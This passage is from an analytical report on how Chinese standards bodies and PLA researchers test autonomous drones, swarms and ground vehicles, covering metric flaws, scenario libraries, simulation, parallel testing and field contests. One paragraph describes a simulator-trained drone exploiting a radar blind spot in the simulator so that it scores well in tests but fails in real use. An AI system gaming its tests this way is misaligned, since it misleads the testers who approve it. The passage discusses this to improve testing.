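| Network recovery time | Time from the failure to a stable network |
| Task allocation efficiency | Tasks assigned ÷ time taken |
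| Resource efficiency | Resources used effectively ÷ resources available |
| Energy efficiency | Energy spent on the task ÷ total energy used |
| Conflict avoidance | Conflicts avoided ÷ conflicts detected |

A poor swarm can score well on several of these measures. If 10 of 100 targets are serious threats and the software rates all 100 as minor, it rates 90 correctly and scores 0.9 for threat assessment despite missing every serious threat. The conflict avoidance measure has a similar flaw, because a swarm that detects only five of 20 impending collisions and avoids those five scores 100%. Reporting missed threats and undetected conflicts separately would fix both problems.

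The two documents also measure intent recognition differently. If an enemy has 20 intents during a trial, and the software gives an answer for ten and gets nine right, it scores 45% under T/CICC 02007-2025 and 90% under T/CICC 02008-2025. Both figures are useful, since the first counts unanswered intents against the software and the second measures how far an operator can trust an answer. A manufacturer who quotes only one should have to say which.

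A replanning score depends on which plan the new one is compared with. Suppose the original plan scored 0.9, the swarm then loses two drones, and the best plan still possible would score 0.75. A new plan that scores 0.72 achieves 0.8 of the original score and 0.96 of the best score still possible. The 0.96 is a fairer measure of the software, while the 0.8 shows how much the mission suffered.

The score for network reconstruction depends on a similar choice, whether to count links against those possible among the surviving vehicles or among the original swarm. If two of ten vehicles fail and 21 direct links remain, the result is 75% of the 28 possible links among the survivors or 47% of the original 45. Neither percentage shows whether all eight survivors can still communicate, because seven vehicles that all link to one another have 21 links even if the eighth is cut off. Recovery time partly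 makes up for this, because T/CICC 02007-2025 stops timing only when the network is connected and meets the needs of the mission. In the physical trial, the ground station orders chosen vehicles to disconnect or go to sleep. A capable enemy would target the best-connected vehicles, so testers should choose those too. Liang's influence measure would help to identify them.

The efficiency measures give higher scores for activity. A swarm that commits every drone at once may score higher on resource efficiency than one that sensibly keeps two in reserve, and allocating tasks quickly doesn't help if they go to the wrong drones.

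### Who decides what the enemy intended

In simulation, testers set the enemy's intent beforehand, so they know the right answer. Under T/CICC 02008-2025, testers in a physical trial determine that intent afterwards through analysis, expert judgement or high-confidence intelligence. Suppose four boats approach a harbour and turn back when defenders appear. They may have been making a feint, or their commander may have abandoned a real attack. An expert who studies their tracks has much the same evidence as the software, so agreement between the two may mean only that they reason alike, especially if the same experts labelled the software's training data.

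The standard doesn't specify how many experts to use, what to do when they disagree, or whether they should decide before seeing the software's answer. An exercise can easily avoid these problems if the opposing commander writes down the plan before the trial and logs every change to it. Real enemies won't provide such a record, so expert judgement may be the best evidence available from operations. Even then, a report should show how often the experts disagreed, because the software's measured accuracy can't be more certain than the answers it is marked against.

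### No pass marks and no sample sizes

Neither standard sets a binding pass mark for a swarm, such as a maximum failure rate. The figures in T/CICC 02007-2025 of 0.8 for threat assessment, 0.8 for the accuracy of warnings and 200 milliseconds for producing a forecast are only examples of what standards usually set. The firm limits in T/CICC 02008-2025 mostly concern the quality of the measurements, such as losing no more than 1% of the data and keeping the vehicles' clocks within 10 milliseconds of each other.

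The evaluation standard grades a combined score of up to 0.35 as "simple intelligence", up to 0.75 as "group collaboration" and anything higher as "swarm intelligence". But a swarm's score may depend on which other swarms it is compared with. For sensing the environment, the standard uses min–max scaling, which turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1. If testers take the lowest and highest values from the swarms they are comparing, two swarms that recognise the weather correctly 96% and 98% of the time get 0 and 1 on that indicator.

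Both standards also contain errors that make parts of them impossible to follow literally. In the evaluation standard, the definitions of the start and end times for one replanning measure are swapped, which makes the response time negative. In the test standard, the instruction under weather recognition is to record the number of points in a task, which was apparently copied from the table for breaking tasks down.

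The lack of a required number of runs is more serious. CICC's terminology standard, T/CICC 02001-2025, defines verification testing as reproducible and as a basis for decisions about deployment. If swarm trials give different outcomes each time, testers can reproduce only the method, and the results have to come from many runs. A system that assesses eight of ten threats correctly reaches 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is 44% to 97%. With 80 of 100 correct, the interval narrows to 71–87%, provided the cases are independent.

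Testing the full set of conditions would take far more runs. Three group sizes, three weather combinations, short or long delays, satellite navigation on or off, and a failed vehicle or none make 72 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 5% in each would take 59 runs without a failure for each combination, or 4,248 in all. No test range could plausibly host that many flights for every software version, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation, with physical trials to check whether the simulator is accurate.

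## Scenario libraries and their transfer from driverless cars to military vehicles

Testing a swarm in every combination of five conditions could take thousands of runs, and a vehicle in the field meets far more than five. Engineers who test driverless cars have the same problem, and their main solution is a scenario library, a structured collection of test situations, each defined by parameters that testers can vary. China has built much of its civil test system around such scenarios, and some of the universities involved also work on military vehicles.

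### How engineers build a library

Engineers begin with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system should work safely. For a campus shuttle, these might be paved roads, speeds below 30 km/h and no snow. The recommended national standard GB/T 45312-2025 also counts the state of the vehicle and its occupants among these conditions, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. The shuttle's scenario library can leave out driving on snow, but it still needs a test of whether the shuttle detects snow and stops.

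Records of ordinary driving, accidents and the roads themselves are expensive to collect and have predictable gaps. *Review on Functional Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* notes that field surveys can map a road to within centimetres, but that the sensors perform much worse in bad weather. A library built from such surveys will tend to have less detail about bad weather, which causes the most trouble.

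Engineers then turn the records into scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes an event in words, such as "a car cuts in from the next lane". A logical scenario describes the same event with parameters and their ranges. *Full Coverage Test Cases Generating Method for Automated Driving System in Logical Scenario* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three parameters for a cut-in: the speed difference between the cars (−10 to 20 metres per second), the gap between them (10 to 100 metres) and the time the manoeuvre takes (2 to 5 seconds). A concrete scenario fixes every parameter, for instance at 6 metres per second, 30 metres and 3 seconds, so that a tester can run it.

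Testers usually run most concrete scenarios in linked simulations and a small selection on a track. *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第2部分*, a draft standard from Beijing's market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局) for track-testing delivery vehicles, shows how exact a track scenario can be. In one test, a child-sized target walks out from between parked vehicles at 5–6.5 km/h, starting when the delivery vehicle is 3.5–4.5 seconds from hitting it.

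### What a coverage figure means

CICC's *复杂智能系统可靠性技术要求* (2025), a voluntary reliability standard numbered T/CICC 35012-2025, has a formula for how well a dataset covers the conditions a system may meet. The engineer divides each parameter's range into intervals, which turns the parameter space into a grid of cells, and calculates:

Coverage = (cells that contain data ÷ all cells) × 100%

Ten conditions with five values each make 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. The standard defines the formula for datasets, but testers can also apply it to test runs. Even if 10,000 runs each test a different combination, they cover only about 0.1% of the total. At one run a minute, testing every combination would take more than 18 years. The standard requires test data to include extreme and boundary conditions, but it only recommends a scenario library and a coverage measure, and it sets no minimum coverage.

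The coverage percentage depends heavily on how finely the grid divides each condition. With two values per condition there are only 1,024 cells, and 10,000 runs could cover them all without being better tests. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester also publishes the intervals. Even 100% coverage wouldn't show how often the system fails in each cell, because one run is enough to fill it. Some empty cells don't matter, such as heavy snow at 35 °C.

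Testers can cover every pair of values for the ten conditions in a few dozen well-chosen runs, far fewer than testing every combination would take. This is enough if every failure depends on at most two conditions, but it could easily miss a recogniser that fails only on wet camouflage netting at dusk.

Min and colleagues, who include staff of a vehicle test centre in Tianjin, keep the whole grid but count each test as also covering neighbouring cells. Their cut-in scenario has 11,776 cells, and by their count 482 tests cover all of them. The same tests would cover 4% under the CICC formula. Each test covers a larger area of the grid where the situation is safe or rare and a smaller area where it is dangerous and common, so the tests cluster around likely collisions.

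By the same count, 482 random tests covered 84.3% of the grid and 482 tests chosen by combinations covered 86.5%. This comparison is weak evidence, because the team designed its method to maximise this score. Better evidence comes from simulation with one driving system, where the team's tests located the boundary of safe performance with an error of 0.08, against 0.19 for the random tests and 0.14 for the combinations.

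The weak point is that the team uses a model of a human driver to decide what is dangerous. The model was trained partly on HighD, a set of recordings from German motorways. A learned system can fail in situations that people find easy, and the method places few tests there. German data may also be a poor guide to Chinese roads. *An Overview of Generation Methods for Autonomous Vehicle Simulation Test Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review from the carmaker FAW, says future libraries should reflect how people drive in China.

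### Sampling hard cases and searching for failures

Ordinary driving is an inefficient test because, as Sang, Jiang and Li (2024), in *自动驾驶汽车的高效对抗性场景测试方法研究*, point out, cars cover long distances and meet little variety of danger. Importance sampling deals with this by running dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

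Here *N* is the number of tests, and *I*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails in situation *x* and 0 otherwise. Situation *x* occurs with frequency *f*(*x*) in use and *q*(*x*) in the tests.

Suppose sudden cut-ins make up 1 in 1,000 encounters on the road, and a tester makes them half of 1,000 tests. The car fails in 50 of those 500 cut-ins and never in the other tests. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A thousand ordinary encounters would probably have included about one cut-in and no failures.

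The calculation assumes that the tester knows *f*, the frequency of each situation in use, and that the tests include every kind of situation in which the system fails. If the car also fails in tunnels and the tester never samples one, the estimate will be too low, with nothing to indicate the error.

Adversarial search does not need to know how often each scenario occurs. A program runs a scenario in simulation, measures how close the vehicle came to a collision, changes the parameters to bring it closer and repeats. This can find failures quickly, but it doesn't estimate how often they will happen. It also relies on an accurate simulator and on near misses leading towards collisions. The second assumption is reasonable for braking distances but less so for a network that recognises a vehicle perfectly until one particular pattern appears on its side, because earlier runs would not show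 that a failure was close.

Min and colleagues also object that the search produces different tests for each system, so a test centre can't easily treat manufacturers equally. But if the list of scenarios is fixed and published, a manufacturer can train its system on it. A sensible test centre would use a common set for comparison and keep some scenarios secret. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026) review newer methods in which learned models, including large language models, generate the scenarios. They see gains in realism and breadth, but testers then have to check the generator too.

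### China's civil rules in 2026

Two of China's best-known scenario collections come from the China Automotive Technology and Research Center (CATARC) in Tianjin and from i-VISTA, a test area in Chongqing. Several cities have their own proving grounds. Shanghai also has a training ground for automated driving, according to the annual report of the city's working group on vehicle testing (上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范推进工作小组, *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）*, 2026).

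In July 2026 China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. A Level 3 system drives by itself in set conditions but may prompt the driver to take over, while a Level 4 system doesn't need a driver as backup. Xinhua reported that manufacturers will have to carry out simulation, track and road tests. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) explains that they must also manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and tell users what the system can't do. Regulators had already conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025.

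| Document | Status in December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| GB 44721-2026 | Mandatory from 1 July 2027 | Safety of Level 3 and 4 systems |
| GB/T 41798-2022, GB/T 44719-2024 and GB/T 47025-2026 | Recommended, but the basis for outside testing under GB 44721-2026 | Track, road and simulation tests |
| GB/T 43267-2023 | Recommended | Hazards without a fault |
| GB/T 46896-2025 and GB/T 46958-2025 | Recommended | Scenario vocabulary and scenario-based safety evaluation |
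| Traffic-rule compliance tests | Draft mandatory standard | Whether a car obeys traffic rules |
| Road Traffic Safety Law revision | Draft law | Approval, permitted conditions of use and liability |

A separate mandatory standard for simpler driver-assistance systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

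GB/T 43267-2023, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, is especially relevant to learned components. A camera and its software may work as designed while the network still fails to detect an overturned lorry because its training data included none. A search for broken parts would not reveal this hazard. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* records that a national committee published six drafts on AI in vehicles in November 2026. One covers testing of "end-to-end" systems, in which a learned model does most of the processing between the sensors and the steering. The six drafts will be guidance, not requirements.

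Under GB 44721-2026, inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety management and a file of safety evidence as well as the results of confirmation tests. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, which track tests alone cannot show. The Beijing draft requires a delivery vehicle to pass all three runs of each test, but three successes rule out only failure rates above 63%. The draft calls only for perception tests in rain, so testers need not run the scenario with the child in those conditions.

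*无人驾驶装备道路测试及示范应用技术规范 第3部分* (2025), a voluntary standard from the Guangzhou industry association 广州市智能网联汽车电子产业发展促进会, specifies one round of each of its 18 scenarios on a dry road, and the whole test ends at the first failure. A vehicle with a 10% chance of failing each scenario would still have a 15% chance of passing all 18. If the PLA copied only the track scenarios, it would be copying the weakest part of the civil system.

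### Evidence of transfer to the military

Chen and Zhang's *军用地面无人机动平台技术发展综述*, a Beijing Institute of Technology review of military ground platforms, gives the best reason to expect transfer. It finds that military and civil vehicles have broadly the same parts (perception, planning, control and a chassis), although their different uses lead to different needs. Researchers at the institute have also worked on civil scenarios. In *面向校园复杂环境的无人驾驶场景库生成方法*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a method for generating a scenario library for driverless vehicles on a campus. Wu works in the same school as Chen and Zhang, but a provincial transport department funded the project, and campus scenarios differ greatly from battlefield ones.

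Beihang University is the lead drafter of *无人车复杂动态场景主动感知与理解技术规范* (2025), a draft standard for mines and ports that covers ground closer to military terrain. Vehicles drive over sand, gravel and mud without road markings. Testers spray water and dust, make fog, and cover a camera or switch off a radar partway through. The vehicle must detect at least 98% of stationary obstacles, and its detection rate may fall by no more than 10% in bad weather. The site is still orderly, with potholes no more than 30 centimetres deep and a clear path at least 2.5 metres wide around every obstacle. The two-metre ditch that trapped the PLA's armoured ambulance would be well outside these limits.

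The Chinese patent *Unmanned aerial vehicle ground dynamic target recognition and tracking scene reliability test* describes a way to generate test cases for drones that recognise and track moving targets on the ground. The method analyses factors such as buildings that block the view, and fits statistical distributions to collected data. Military reconnaissance drones and police drones both need to recognise and track such targets, and the patent's abstract does not mention a military user.

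The most direct institutional link is T/CICC 35012-2025, which recommends scenario libraries and coverage measures. Its drafters include organisations that work on weapons, namely a software evaluation centre of the Chinese ordnance industry and institutes of the state shipbuilding and defence electronics groups. However, the drafters also include an electric power institute and an agricultural university, and the text applies to complex intelligent systems in general.

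The evidence of transfer is thin. These documents show shared researchers, institutes and methods, which makes military use of the methods plausible, but none shows a PLA test body using a civil scenario library or accepting results from one in an approval decision. The PLA may well have unpublished libraries of its own, and civil methods could also have reached it through its ground-vehicle contests.

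### What carries over

Scenarios that test perception and navigation should transfer best. A military lorry also has to follow a route and detect people, ditches and sensor failures, and testers can stage these situations on a closed range with much the same equipment as they use for cars. The three levels of scenario also apply to military systems. For example, "a drone loses satellite navigation near a jammer" is a functional scenario, and the jammer's power, distance and switch-on time are parameters.

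Pass criteria are harder to transfer because many of them come from traffic rules. T/CTS 34-2025 is a road-safety association's standard for simulated traffic-rule tests, and its drafters include a police ministry research centre and the technology company Baidu. It is of little use for testing a vehicle that crosses a field. A response that is safe on civilian roads can also be wrong in combat. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's draft requires a delivery vehicle to stop and switch on its hazard lights within five seconds of a simulated software failure. A supply vehicle that did the same under artillery fire would be an easy target.

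The PLA also lacks combat data from which to build scenarios. Car companies can record traffic every day, but China has not fought a major war since 1979. Exercises can fill some of the gap, though they reflect what the organisers expect an enemy to do.

Even good data on how often each situation occurs could mislead, because an enemy can make a rare situation common, as with the painted pattern that fools a recogniser. If an opponent made sudden cut-ins half of all encounters, the car in the earlier example would fail in 5% of encounters instead of 1 in 10,000, although its failure rate within cut-ins would still be 10%. Military testers should therefore report a result for each kind of situation rather than one average.

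## Simulation, digital twins and parallel testing

Testers who want a separate result for each kind of situation need far more runs than they can fly or drive, so they have to simulate most runs. The 2023 survey *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* found that most researchers who test driverless vehicles rely on simulation because real tests take so long. It also warned that an inaccurate model can spoil the evaluation. Parallel testing (平行测试) is a Chinese research approach to this problem, in which real trials run alongside a virtual counterpart and each is used to correct the other.

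### From parallel systems to parallel testing

The approach grew out of work by Wang Fei-Yue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2004 he proposed a way to study systems that are too complicated to describe with a few equations, such as a city's traffic. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023) sets out its three steps, known together as ACP:

- **Artificial system.** Researchers build a computer model of the whole system, including the people in it. For a city, this means simulated drivers who choose their own routes.
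- **Computational experiment.** They try things in the model that would be too costly or dangerous in reality, such as closing a bridge at rush hour.
- **Parallel execution.** They run the model alongside the real city. Traffic counts correct the model, and the model's results help officials to set the traffic lights.

A digital twin is a virtual model of one particular system that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. It has much in common with a parallel system. According to the survey, twins only describe a system, while parallel systems also predict its behaviour and guide it. This distinction isn't very sharp in practice. The survey lists many digital twins that engineers used to design and test driver-assistance systems, which surely involves some prediction.

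*Parallel Robotics and Parallel Unmanned Systems* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to drones, driverless vehicles and unmanned boats. It proposed one platform for testing these machines, training them and supporting them in real work, and outlined a version based on ROS and Gazebo, open-source software for controlling and simulating robots. The paper presents a framework and discusses possible applications, but does not report trials. But Wang directed a research centre for military computational experiments and parallel systems at the National University of Defense Technology, which gave the theory a direct route into PLA research. He has since worked with engineers at an information-systems laboratory on the command of unmanned forces, the subject of *Parallel unmanned command and control system based on PREA loop* (Li Xuesong, Li Qingwei and colleagues, 2025).

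The best-known work on testing concerns road vehicles. *Parallel testing of vehicle intelligence via virtual-real interaction* (Li Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a closed loop that runs itself and gives a vehicle more challenging tests. The paper presents this as a way to speed up evaluation and development, but its abstract gives no figure for the gain. *From Software-Defined Vehicles to Self-Driving Vehicles* (Han, Cao and colleagues, 2018) reports that parallel testing methods were used at a driverless-vehicle competition in Changshu in 2016, but doesn't give the results.

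Better figures exist for a related method, which combines real and virtual elements. *Can combined virtual-real testing speed up autonomous vehicle testing?* (Zhang, Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it saved about 40–70% compared with real-world testing in field experiments on automatic emergency braking. At the upper end, a tester could do roughly three times as many runs for the same effort. This is useful, but testing for rare failures can require thousands of times as many runs.

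### One turn of the loop

Suppose testers want to evaluate a drone that searches a wood for vehicles near an enemy jammer. They first fly the real drone, which transmits its position, speed, camera images and decisions to the virtual range. Instruments on the ground add the weather and the jammer's power. A virtual copy of the drone then flies the same route. If the real drone lost satellite navigation 800 metres from the jammer and the virtual one only at 500 metres, the engineers need to correct the jammer model before running more simulations, which would otherwise be too optimistic.

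The virtual range then generates thousands of variations, for example by moving the jammer, dimming the light or adding a second vehicle, and runs the drone's software through them. The testers choose a few for the next real flights and use the data from those flights to correct the model again.

Li Li and colleagues' loop favours harder tests, which are good at exposing faults in the drone. A tester might instead use real flights to expose faults in the simulator, choosing cases where it is least reliable, perhaps with the jammer behind a hill. With only ten real flights available, each one used to find the drone's weaknesses leaves fewer for checking the simulator.

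Researchers have built parts of such a loop for cars. In an experiment in *Digital Quadruplets for Cyber-Physical-Social Systems based Parallel Driving* (2020), people drove several real vehicles while virtual vehicles learned from them and sent guidance back. Waiting time made the virtual vehicles work at longer time intervals than the real ones. The longer intervals may be tolerable for advising a driver but would be a serious problem in a test that depends on split-second reactions.

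*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that continues a road test in simulation from the moment a safety driver takes over from the software. This shows what the software would have done, which a road test alone can't. In one test, a car was turning left across the path of another vehicle when the safety driver braked and let the other vehicle pass at 19 km/h. In the simulated continuation, the software went first and completed the turn with gentler braking, so the researchers concluded that the takeover had been unnecessary.

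Their conclusion depends on the other vehicle slowing down to yield, as it did in the simulation. If the real driver would not have yielded, the takeover may have prevented a crash. This weakness would be worse in a military version, because an enemy has good reason not to yield.

### The parallel battlefield

PLA researchers first applied Wang's approach to training. *Study on The Theory and Technology of Parallel Training* (2017), by Dong, Guo and Wang Yulong of the Academy of Army Armored Force in Beijing, proposed linking real vehicles, crewed simulators and computer-generated forces in one virtual battlefield. Real tanks would report their positions and condition, and software would calculate the effects of fire and report the damage back to the tanks. A simulated gun could then "destroy" a real tank, whose crew would have to stop fighting.

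Dong and Guo also co-wrote a much broader plan, this time for testing. In *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that traditional test and appraisal is inadequate for intelligent unmanned systems and propose testing them throughout their lives. Their parallel battlefield joins physical, virtual and cognitive parts. The cognitive part presumably covers the judgements of commanders and software, although the abstract doesn't define it.

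Much of the plan depends on an accurate mapping between the physical and virtual battlefields. The accuracy required depends on what the system senses. A simulated forest that looks convincing to a person may still mislead a neural network, which can respond to fine patterns in the image that people ignore.

Red and blue forces then fight on the virtual battlefield. In Chinese exercises, red is normally the PLA and blue its opponent. Liu and colleagues would improve the models alongside these battles, so that the same activity reveals a system's weaknesses and helps to fix them. The improved system then moves from simulation to reality ("Sim2Real"), where real equipment has to reproduce the simulated results. People and machines would work together in these tests, under a control system that links a central cloud to the equipment in the field.

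The final element, confidence analysis, may be the most valuable because it should show how far to trust a result that came partly from a model. The abstract mentions it but doesn't describe a method, so it's unclear whether Liu and colleagues would set a minimum number of real trials or lower their confidence when simulated and real results disagree.

The plan is a research proposal, and there is no public record that PLA testers have adopted or used it. Liu and colleagues analyze its feasibility, discuss key technologies and make recommendations, but their abstract mentions no working system or measurements.

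Other specialists also describe parallel battlefields as something still to be built. Qian, Wang and Lu, engineers at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, found gaps between what exists and what such a battlefield needs (*Thoughts and Explorations on the Construction of Digital Parallel Battlefield*, 2025). Xiong and Li complain that current combat simulations are slow to reflect a changing situation and can't update their physical models (*Digital twin battlefield*, 2025). Du, Deng and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences concluded that traditional test-environment architectures couldn't solve the new problems of testing intelligent systems, and proposed another (*Design of Intelligent System Test Environment Architecture Based on Data Evolution*, 2025).

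Liu and colleagues want to integrate testing with warfare. *Research on Construction Method of Digital-Intelligent Parallel Battlefield for Air Defense* (2025), by Wang Gang, Yang and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University, proposes one parallel battlefield for research, combat, testing, practical operation and training. Sharing models would save money and let testers learn quickly from exercises. But combining these activities also carries a risk, because the system would keep improving while test results apply only to the version tested. The PLA would therefore have to freeze the system before each approval decision.

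### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Test ranges can link real and simulated equipment without adopting the whole theory of parallel systems, usually through live-virtual-constructive (LVC) simulation. LVC combines people operating real equipment (live), people operating simulators (virtual), and computer-simulated forces and equipment for which people make only the main decisions (constructive). A range with two real drones could use LVC to test how they perform in a battle involving 50 drones.

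Xue and Pan (2024), in *Design and Implementation of a Joint Simulation Test Platform Based on LVC*, describe a platform of this kind from ASN UAV Test Jingbian, a drone-testing company. It connects real weapon systems, simulators, fully digital models and what they call semi-physical systems, such as guidance equipment in a hardware-in-the-loop test. Adapters translate between the equipment's different data formats, and shared software passes messages and synchronizes clocks.

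Before a test, staff choose the equipment and models, set the parameters and store the plan in a database. The platform then sends the plan to each participating computer, synchronises them and records the data they exchange. While the battle runs, staff can watch it on a display made up of six projectors or screens, and can intervene. Afterwards they extract the records and calculate effectiveness scores. Xue and Pan write that the simulation engine can handle from dozens to millions of entities.

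They implemented the platform, partly with commercial software from a Beijing company, and praise its flexibility and its "friendly and beautiful" interface. However, they report no comparison between its results and real flights. Their paper is evidence that a drone-testing company can connect the platform's components, but not that the combined results are correct.

Network delays are one reason the results could be wrong. Dong and colleagues want their system to include weapons that fly at Mach 5 or faster. At sea level, a weapon flying at Mach 5 covers about 170 metres in a tenth of a second, so a short delay could make the system record a miss as a hit.

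Dong and colleagues' system also has to handle lost connections. If a real vehicle's data stop for a few cycles, the system estimates its position by extending a smooth curve through its recent movements. After a set number of cycles, a computer-controlled copy takes the vehicle's place, and the crew may rejoin later. This makes sense in training because the exercise can continue, but in a test it could corrupt the evidence. If the link to a learning-enabled drone fails for five minutes and a scripted copy finds the target, that success is not evidence of the drone's ability. A test report should therefore mark every such substitution and leave it out of the drone's score.

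LVC tests also produce large amounts of varied data. Jin and Bao (2026), in *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, suggest using large language models and causal inference to analyse test data from military intelligent systems. These tools could help find the cause of an odd failure among thousands of records, but testers would still need to check the tools' explanations against the records.

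### Checking the simulator

A simulator is valid if its results are close enough to reality for the decision at hand. Testers can check this by comparing a drone's simulated and real paths, target detection distances, or mission completion rates. The survey *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* found no way to quantify the gap between simulation and reality that works across different environments and applications, so testers have to measure it case by case.

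Comparing simulated and real results is a weak check when there are few real trials. Suppose a drone succeeds in 95% of simulated missions and in 17 of 20 real ones (85%). If its true success rate were 95%, it would still have an 8% chance of 17 or fewer successes in 20 flights, so testers using the usual 5% threshold would not reject the simulator.

But they shouldn't conclude that the simulator is accurate, because a handful of flights may be too few to show a significant difference. If the drone's real success rate is 85%, it fails three times as often as the simulator predicts, yet 20 flights have only a 35% chance of exposing the error. A hundred flights would raise that chance to 94%.

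An overall success rate can also hide errors that cancel out. A simulator might make targets too hard to see in daylight and too easy to see in fog, yet match the real average success rate across both conditions. Testers should compare each condition separately, though this splits the real flights into even smaller groups. They should also compare the reasons for failure. Equal failure rates would be a coincidence if real drones failed because they lost communication and simulated ones failed because they missed targets.

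Some Chinese researchers have run their simulators with real equipment. Li Shuang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Realization of Simulation TestBed for Intelligent Unmanned Swarm System*, built a testbed for swarms and tried it on a communications relay between fixed-wing drones and on a line of real and simulated vehicles. They describe the data as accurate and reliable, but their abstract gives no error figures.

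### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Simulated and real results can support each other, provided that testers allow for the simulator's bias, meaning the consistent difference between its failure rate and the real one. More runs reduce the random error but leave the bias unchanged:

total error² = random error² + bias error²

Suppose a drone fails in 1,000 of 10,000 simulated missions, or 10%. The standard error, a measure of the typical random error, is only 0.3 percentage points, but past comparisons suggest the simulator is typically off by 5 points in either direction. The drone also fails in 4 of 25 real flights, or 16%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. To combine the two estimates, the tester weights each by 1 divided by the square of its total error, so the more reliable estimate counts more.

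| Evidence | Estimated failure rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs, ignoring bias | 10.0% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 simulated runs, allowing for bias | 10.0% | 5.0 |
| 25 real flights | 16.0% | 7.3 |
| 10,000 simulated runs and 25 real flights | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs and 25 real flights | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| 10,000 simulated runs and 100 real flights | 13.9% | 3.0 |

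The last two rows assume that the additional runs and flights fail at the same rates as before. Another 990,000 simulated runs make almost no difference to the error, while 75 more real flights reduce it by about a quarter. Without real flights, the error can't fall below 5 points, however many simulations the tester runs. A tester who ignored the bias would report a failure rate between about 9.4% and 10.6%, but with 25 real flights and an allowance for bias, the range is roughly 4% to 20%.

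The assumed bias of 5 points is the least well-supported number here. Twenty-five flights are too few to confirm it, and a figure from last year's drone may not apply to this year's. If the simulator is usually accurate but badly wrong about one new kind of camouflage, even the wider range will be too narrow. A sensible report would show how the answer changes with a bias of 2 or 10 points.

### What simulation can and can't replace

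There is a strong case for simulation despite these limits. Wu and Chen (2025) point out in *Design and Implementation of Collaborative Operation and Evaluation System* that real combat trials are difficult and expensive to run. Simulation also avoids the risk of injuring people in a crash. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* cites research on robots in which simulated tests revealed most of the bugs that outdoor tests had found, and several that outdoor tests could not have detected. A simulator can find bugs without estimating the failure rate accurately, so even a mediocre one can be useful early in development.

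The advantage is greatest for rare events. Han and colleagues describe a University of Michigan study in which importance sampling shortened the evaluation of a simulated car by a factor of 300 to 100,000. The Michigan team based its simulated drivers on 1.3 million miles of recorded driving, but the PLA has no recent combat data and has to invent its simulated enemy. That enemy does only what its designers expected or what its training rewarded.

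A subtler danger is that developers tune a system to the simulator, which can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. A drone trained in thousands of virtual battles will exploit anything that helps it win, including errors in the simulator. If the simulated radar can't detect anything below 50 metres, the drone may learn to fly at 40. It will then score very well in every test on the same simulator, but may be shot down on its first real mission.

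Parallel systems are especially prone to this because their designers often combine training and testing. *Parallel Learning* (Li Li, Lin and colleagues, 2017) proposed using artificial systems to extract useful data for machine learning. *An Intelligent Architecture for Cognitive Autonomous Driving Based on Parallel Testing* (Wang Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a single framework for training, testing and evaluating driverless cars. This is efficient for developers, who want each failure to improve the next version. But it makes the results less reliable for a body that has to approve the system, because the system may have trained on the same scenarios used to test it.

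One partial remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers randomly vary the simulated world during training. If the lowest height the radar can detect changes from one battle to the next, flying at 40 metres no longer works reliably. This helps only with features that the developers think to vary, and only if the real values fall within the range they chose.

An approving body can protect itself by keeping some scenarios secret and by using its own simulator, built by a different team. The second simulator will have errors too, and some may be the same if both teams used the same radar data. But if a drone scores much worse in it than in the simulator where it trained, the testers will know something is wrong before they launch a real drone.

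## Field competitions as test venues

Field competitions set machines from many developers the same tasks on the same ground and let outsiders watch. A drone that has learned to exploit a simulator's errors gains nothing from them there, because the terrain is real and someone other than its developer chose it. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made the format famous with its races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s. China began a similar civil contest in 2009, and the PLA has since run its own for ground vehicles, boats, drones and software.

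### The army's ground-vehicle challenge

English-language sources call the army's contest, 跨越险阻, "Overcoming Obstacles", "Crossing Obstacles" or "Conquer Obstacle". In 2016 the army's Equipment Department sponsored it, and 73 teams from 44 universities, institutes and companies entered, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize Unmanned Ground System Challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016*. After a week of preliminaries at Tahe, in the northern province of Heilongjiang, 22 teams advanced to a final in Beijing. There the machines carried out missions in open country, searched an urban battlefield and hauled loads through mountains.

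The organisers divided the entrants into five groups by platform, weight, function and structure, so trucks were not compared with legged robots. *An Autonomous Robot Contest* (2016) describes the first group as highly autonomous cars, with finalists that included converted civilian SUVs and a tracked vehicle from a military transport institute. Popular Science's *China's army hosts an autonomous robot contest* reported that other groups were for small tracked robots, legged robots and cargo trucks.

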